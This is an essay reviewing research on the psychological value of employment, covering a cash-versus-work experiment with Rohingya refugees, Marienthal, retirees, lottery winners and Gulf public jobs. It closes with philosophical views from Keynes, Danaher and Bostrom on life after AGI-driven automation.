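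Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the effects of having a job from the effects of being paid in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees. They had fled Myanmar for camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal jobs, and none had worked in the previous two weeks. The researchers picked five people in each of 149 camp blocks and randomly assigned each block to one of three arrangements for eight weeks.

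| Group | Blocks | What people did | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 33 | Answered a short weekly survey | 50 taka ($0.60) |
| Cash | 33 | Answered a short weekly survey | 450 taka ($5.30) |
| Work | 83 | Answered the survey and worked about three days a week | 450 taka on average |

Workers walked around the block four times a day and recorded what 15 neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours per working day. The researchers told them the work would give aid organisations a better understanding of life in the camps. The pay was high by local standards, since the average participant had only 195 taka in savings.

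At the end, the work group scored 0.21 units higher than the comparison group on a wellbeing index that covered depression, stress, self-worth, life satisfaction and similar measures. The cash group scored only 0.06 units higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Work reduced the proportion of people with symptoms of depression by ten percentage points, and workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Cash improved life satisfaction about as much as work did, but it matched work on few other measures.

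The researchers then asked the workers what pay they would accept for one more week. About two-thirds would work for nothing (Hussam and colleagues give 66% in their abstract and 69% in the text). Of these, 77%, or roughly half of all the workers, would keep working unpaid rather than take 200 taka for an easier activity. The average refugee had saved that same amount.

The most likely reason is that the job made people feel more valuable to their families. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that meeting neighbours or serving the community explained the benefit. A refugee whose family depends on her has a reason for self-respect even if the economy as a whole doesn't depend on her work.

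The job was unusually pleasant, though, and people had very little to do without it. Participants typically spent about eight waking hours a day on things like napping or sitting idle, whereas people in a rich automated society would have much more to do. The workers also had reason to believe that somebody needed their records. Nobody knows whether the job would have helped them as much if they had known that a camera could do it better. With AGI, most workers would know that a machine could do their jobs better.

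From October 2020 to April 2024, a programme in Marienthal offered a job to everyone there who had been unemployed for more than a year, at a cost of almost €30,000 per participant per year, according to Lehner (2023). Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, found that it improved participants' finances and other parts of their wellbeing, but not their physical health. Long-term unemployment fell sharply, without putting other people out of work. But participants gained both work and pay, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

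### Five groups compared

Chan and colleagues compare five groups of people who don't work, don't need to, or don't depend on an ordinary job. The quality of the evidence varies a lot.

| Group | Main finding | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Lower life satisfaction and worse health | Strong: many studies follow people over time or examine factory closures |
| Retired people | More than 90% are satisfied with their lives | Good: large American surveys over decades, plus studies that follow people into retirement |
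| Lottery winners | 85% to 89% keep working | Fairly good, but these studies measured work rather than wellbeing |
| Financially dependent spouses | Wellbeing depends mostly on whether they wanted to stay at home | Limited: a few studies of people who were not assigned at random |
| Citizens of Gulf states | Secure government jobs go with high wellbeing | Weak: comparisons between people in different kinds of job |

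Factory closures are useful to researchers because good and bad workers lose their jobs together. After closures in Denmark, workers' risk of dying was 79% higher in the first year and still 11% higher 20 years later, despite the country's generous welfare system. Yet some research finds that unemployed people feel about as good from day to day, on average, as people with jobs, because they spend more time on leisure and less on work they don't enjoy. They are still much less satisfied with their lives. This combination is what we would expect if unemployment mainly damages people's standing.

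Retirement usually does no such damage. In one study that followed people through it, about 70% felt much the same as before, 25% felt worse for a time and then recovered, and 5% felt better. No group had a lasting decline, although the study included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring. However, retirement speeds up the decline of memory and thinking, and on average it slightly reduces people's sense of purpose. People who leave hard jobs with little freedom, though, often gain a sense of purpose.

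The lottery studies are less conclusive than they look. The average prize in a Swedish study was just under $400,000, which would pay only $20,000 a year at 5%, so many winners couldn't afford to stop working. In an American study, those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, enough for $260,000 a year at the same rate. A few huge prizes may have raised that average, but many of these people must have been working by choice. Winners were more likely to keep working if their job was rewarding or central to their identity. Many of the Swedish winners used the money to cut their hours or take a few weeks off.

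In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private ones. Many young people in the Gulf have preferred to wait unemployed for a government job. People can evidently be content in jobs that a government provides partly to share oil money. But these jobs also offered higher pay and lighter work, so the workers' happiness may have little to do with feeling needed.

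### Choosing not to work

Chan and colleagues attribute the differences between these groups to choice, social context, and whether people can get what a job provides from other sources.

Between 20% and 30% of retired people say they had to stop working, for example because of illness or job loss. This group reports worse physical and mental health than people who retired voluntarily, even when researchers account for income and earlier health. In one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were doing worst, even compared with those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

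It also matters whether people can change their minds later. Women with their own income find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living drops by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many women had given up paid work to raise children. Citizens can become dependent on a government in a similar way. When Gulf governments cut subsidies after oil prices fell, people protested, and the authorities often responded with repression.

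A basic income after AGI would give most people less freedom than a lottery prize gives the winner. The winner can usually go back to work, but someone living on a government payment might have no job to go back to.

### Volunteering and public jobs

Other activities can replace some of what a job provides. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier, more satisfied and more purposeful than those who don't. These benefits appear with as little as one hour a week and barely grow beyond two. Healthy and cheerful people are also more likely to volunteer, so volunteering may explain only part of the difference. Grandparents who occasionally look after their grandchildren tend to have better mental health, but being the main carer often causes stress.

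Longer-term evidence comes from the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects during the Great Depression. Taking part had no visible effect on their wages or employment at first, but it raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6% and lengthened their lives by about a year. As in Marienthal's recent programme, the men received both work and pay.

Having activities available may not be enough. The men of Marienthal had a library, political groups and a workmen's club, but most of them used these less than when they had jobs. An appointment with someone who will notice if they don't come may do people more good than access to a library, and one or two a week might be enough for many people.

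### Retiring from unemployment

A large part of the misery of unemployment seems to come from being someone who is supposed to be working. The most striking evidence comes from Germans who were unemployed until they reached retirement age. When they became pensioners, their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when unemployed people passed the early retirement age. The main change was that nobody expected them to have a job any more, so these findings are close to a direct test of how much that expectation matters.

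Unemployment also hurts less when others are out of work too. In Britain, it did less harm to people whose partner was unemployed or who lived in a region where many others of the same sex were unemployed. Men generally suffer more than women from losing a job, presumably because others expect them to earn and they have fewer respected roles outside work.

Money matters as well. When factories closed during the Great Recession, depression rose almost four times as much among affected American workers as among affected Europeans, who had better public support. Americans and Europeans also have different attitudes to work, so public support may not explain the whole gap. But within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the harm to health and the risk of suicide.

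### Keynes, Danaher and Bostrom

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times richer within a century and would have nearly solved the problem of making a living. He thought of this "with dread" because he believed evolution had shaped people to struggle for subsistence. Without that struggle, they would lose their traditional purpose and have to learn to use their freedom well.

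Keynes saw the idle rich as an advance guard trying out life without wages for everybody else, and thought most of them had failed disastrously. He expected people to want some work for a long time to come, and suggested sharing it out in three-hour shifts. He hoped they would eventually stop admiring money-making and "prefer the good to the useful".

Keynes judged the rich from his own impressions, not from a study. Retired people are a much larger group already living without wages, and most of them seem to manage well. The refugees who gained so much from working two or three hours a day are slight evidence for his idea of three-hour shifts.

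The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most jobs are bad for people and getting worse, so we should welcome the chance to be rid of them. He worries more about life outside work, where people may have nothing important left to achieve if machines also make the discoveries and solve society's problems. His preferred answer is a life built around games, broadly defined, in which people set themselves challenges and develop skills for their own sake. Chess players already do this, although they know a phone plays better. But a refugee who wants to be useful to her family might not see a game as a substitute for that.

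Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. Many leisure activities would then lose their practical purpose too. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and a machine might even be better at bringing up children. Bostrom thinks that pleasure, rich experience and activities done for their own sake would remain, and that people could adopt artificial goals to have something to strive for. Some purposes might also survive because one person wants something from another person in particular. If a man has promised to visit his friend, a robot can't keep the promise for him, however capable it is.

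Others reject the idea that worth depends on demand. Ruan argues that a price is only a partial sign of value, because it also reflects scarcity, property rights and market power. A digital service that costs almost nothing can do immense good, and a monopolist can charge a lot for something harmful. Ruan would instead measure value by how much something adds to people's lasting ability to live well. On this view, a fall in wages shows that a kind of work has become cheap to replace, not that the people who did it matter less.

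This is right as a moral claim, since we don't think a child or a retired nurse is worth less for earning nothing. But it is hard to live by when others don't share it. The unemployed Germans could have told themselves that their worth didn't depend on a job, yet they felt better only when society stopped expecting them to have one. Believing in equal worth also doesn't give anyone an income or bargaining power.

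### If nobody had a job

All these people lived in societies where most other people worked. Marienthal was only a partial exception, because its people remembered their own jobs and could compare themselves with the villages nearby. When schoolchildren wrote about what they wanted for Christmas, the presents Marienthal children asked for cost a third as much as those that children in neighbouring villages wanted.

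If nobody had a job, there would be no working neighbours to look down on the unemployed, and the British evidence suggests the stigma would weaken. This might help most with the harm that unemployment does even to people with enough money. It would not help with poverty. The Danish study also found that job loss raised the risk of death more where local unemployment was high.

Other comfortable groups might become less content. Many retired people regard their leisure as a reward for decades of work, and someone who had never worked couldn't see it that way. Volunteers might feel less useful if machines could do everything they do. Keynes thought the desire to feel superior might be insatiable. People would still compare themselves with one another, and without careers they might compete over wealth, looks or family. If a few families owned the machines, most people would have little chance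 of rising in a ranking based on wealth.

Before any of that, there would probably be a long period in which only some people had lost their jobs. The existing evidence applies best to this period, because displaced workers would still live among people who expected them to work. Governments could ease the stigma by letting more of them retire early. Paying a displaced 58-year-old a pension instead of unemployment benefit might make her happier even if the amount stayed the same. Early retirement would suit a 30-year-old less well, because she would spend decades as a retiree, and people respect retirees mainly for having already had a working life.
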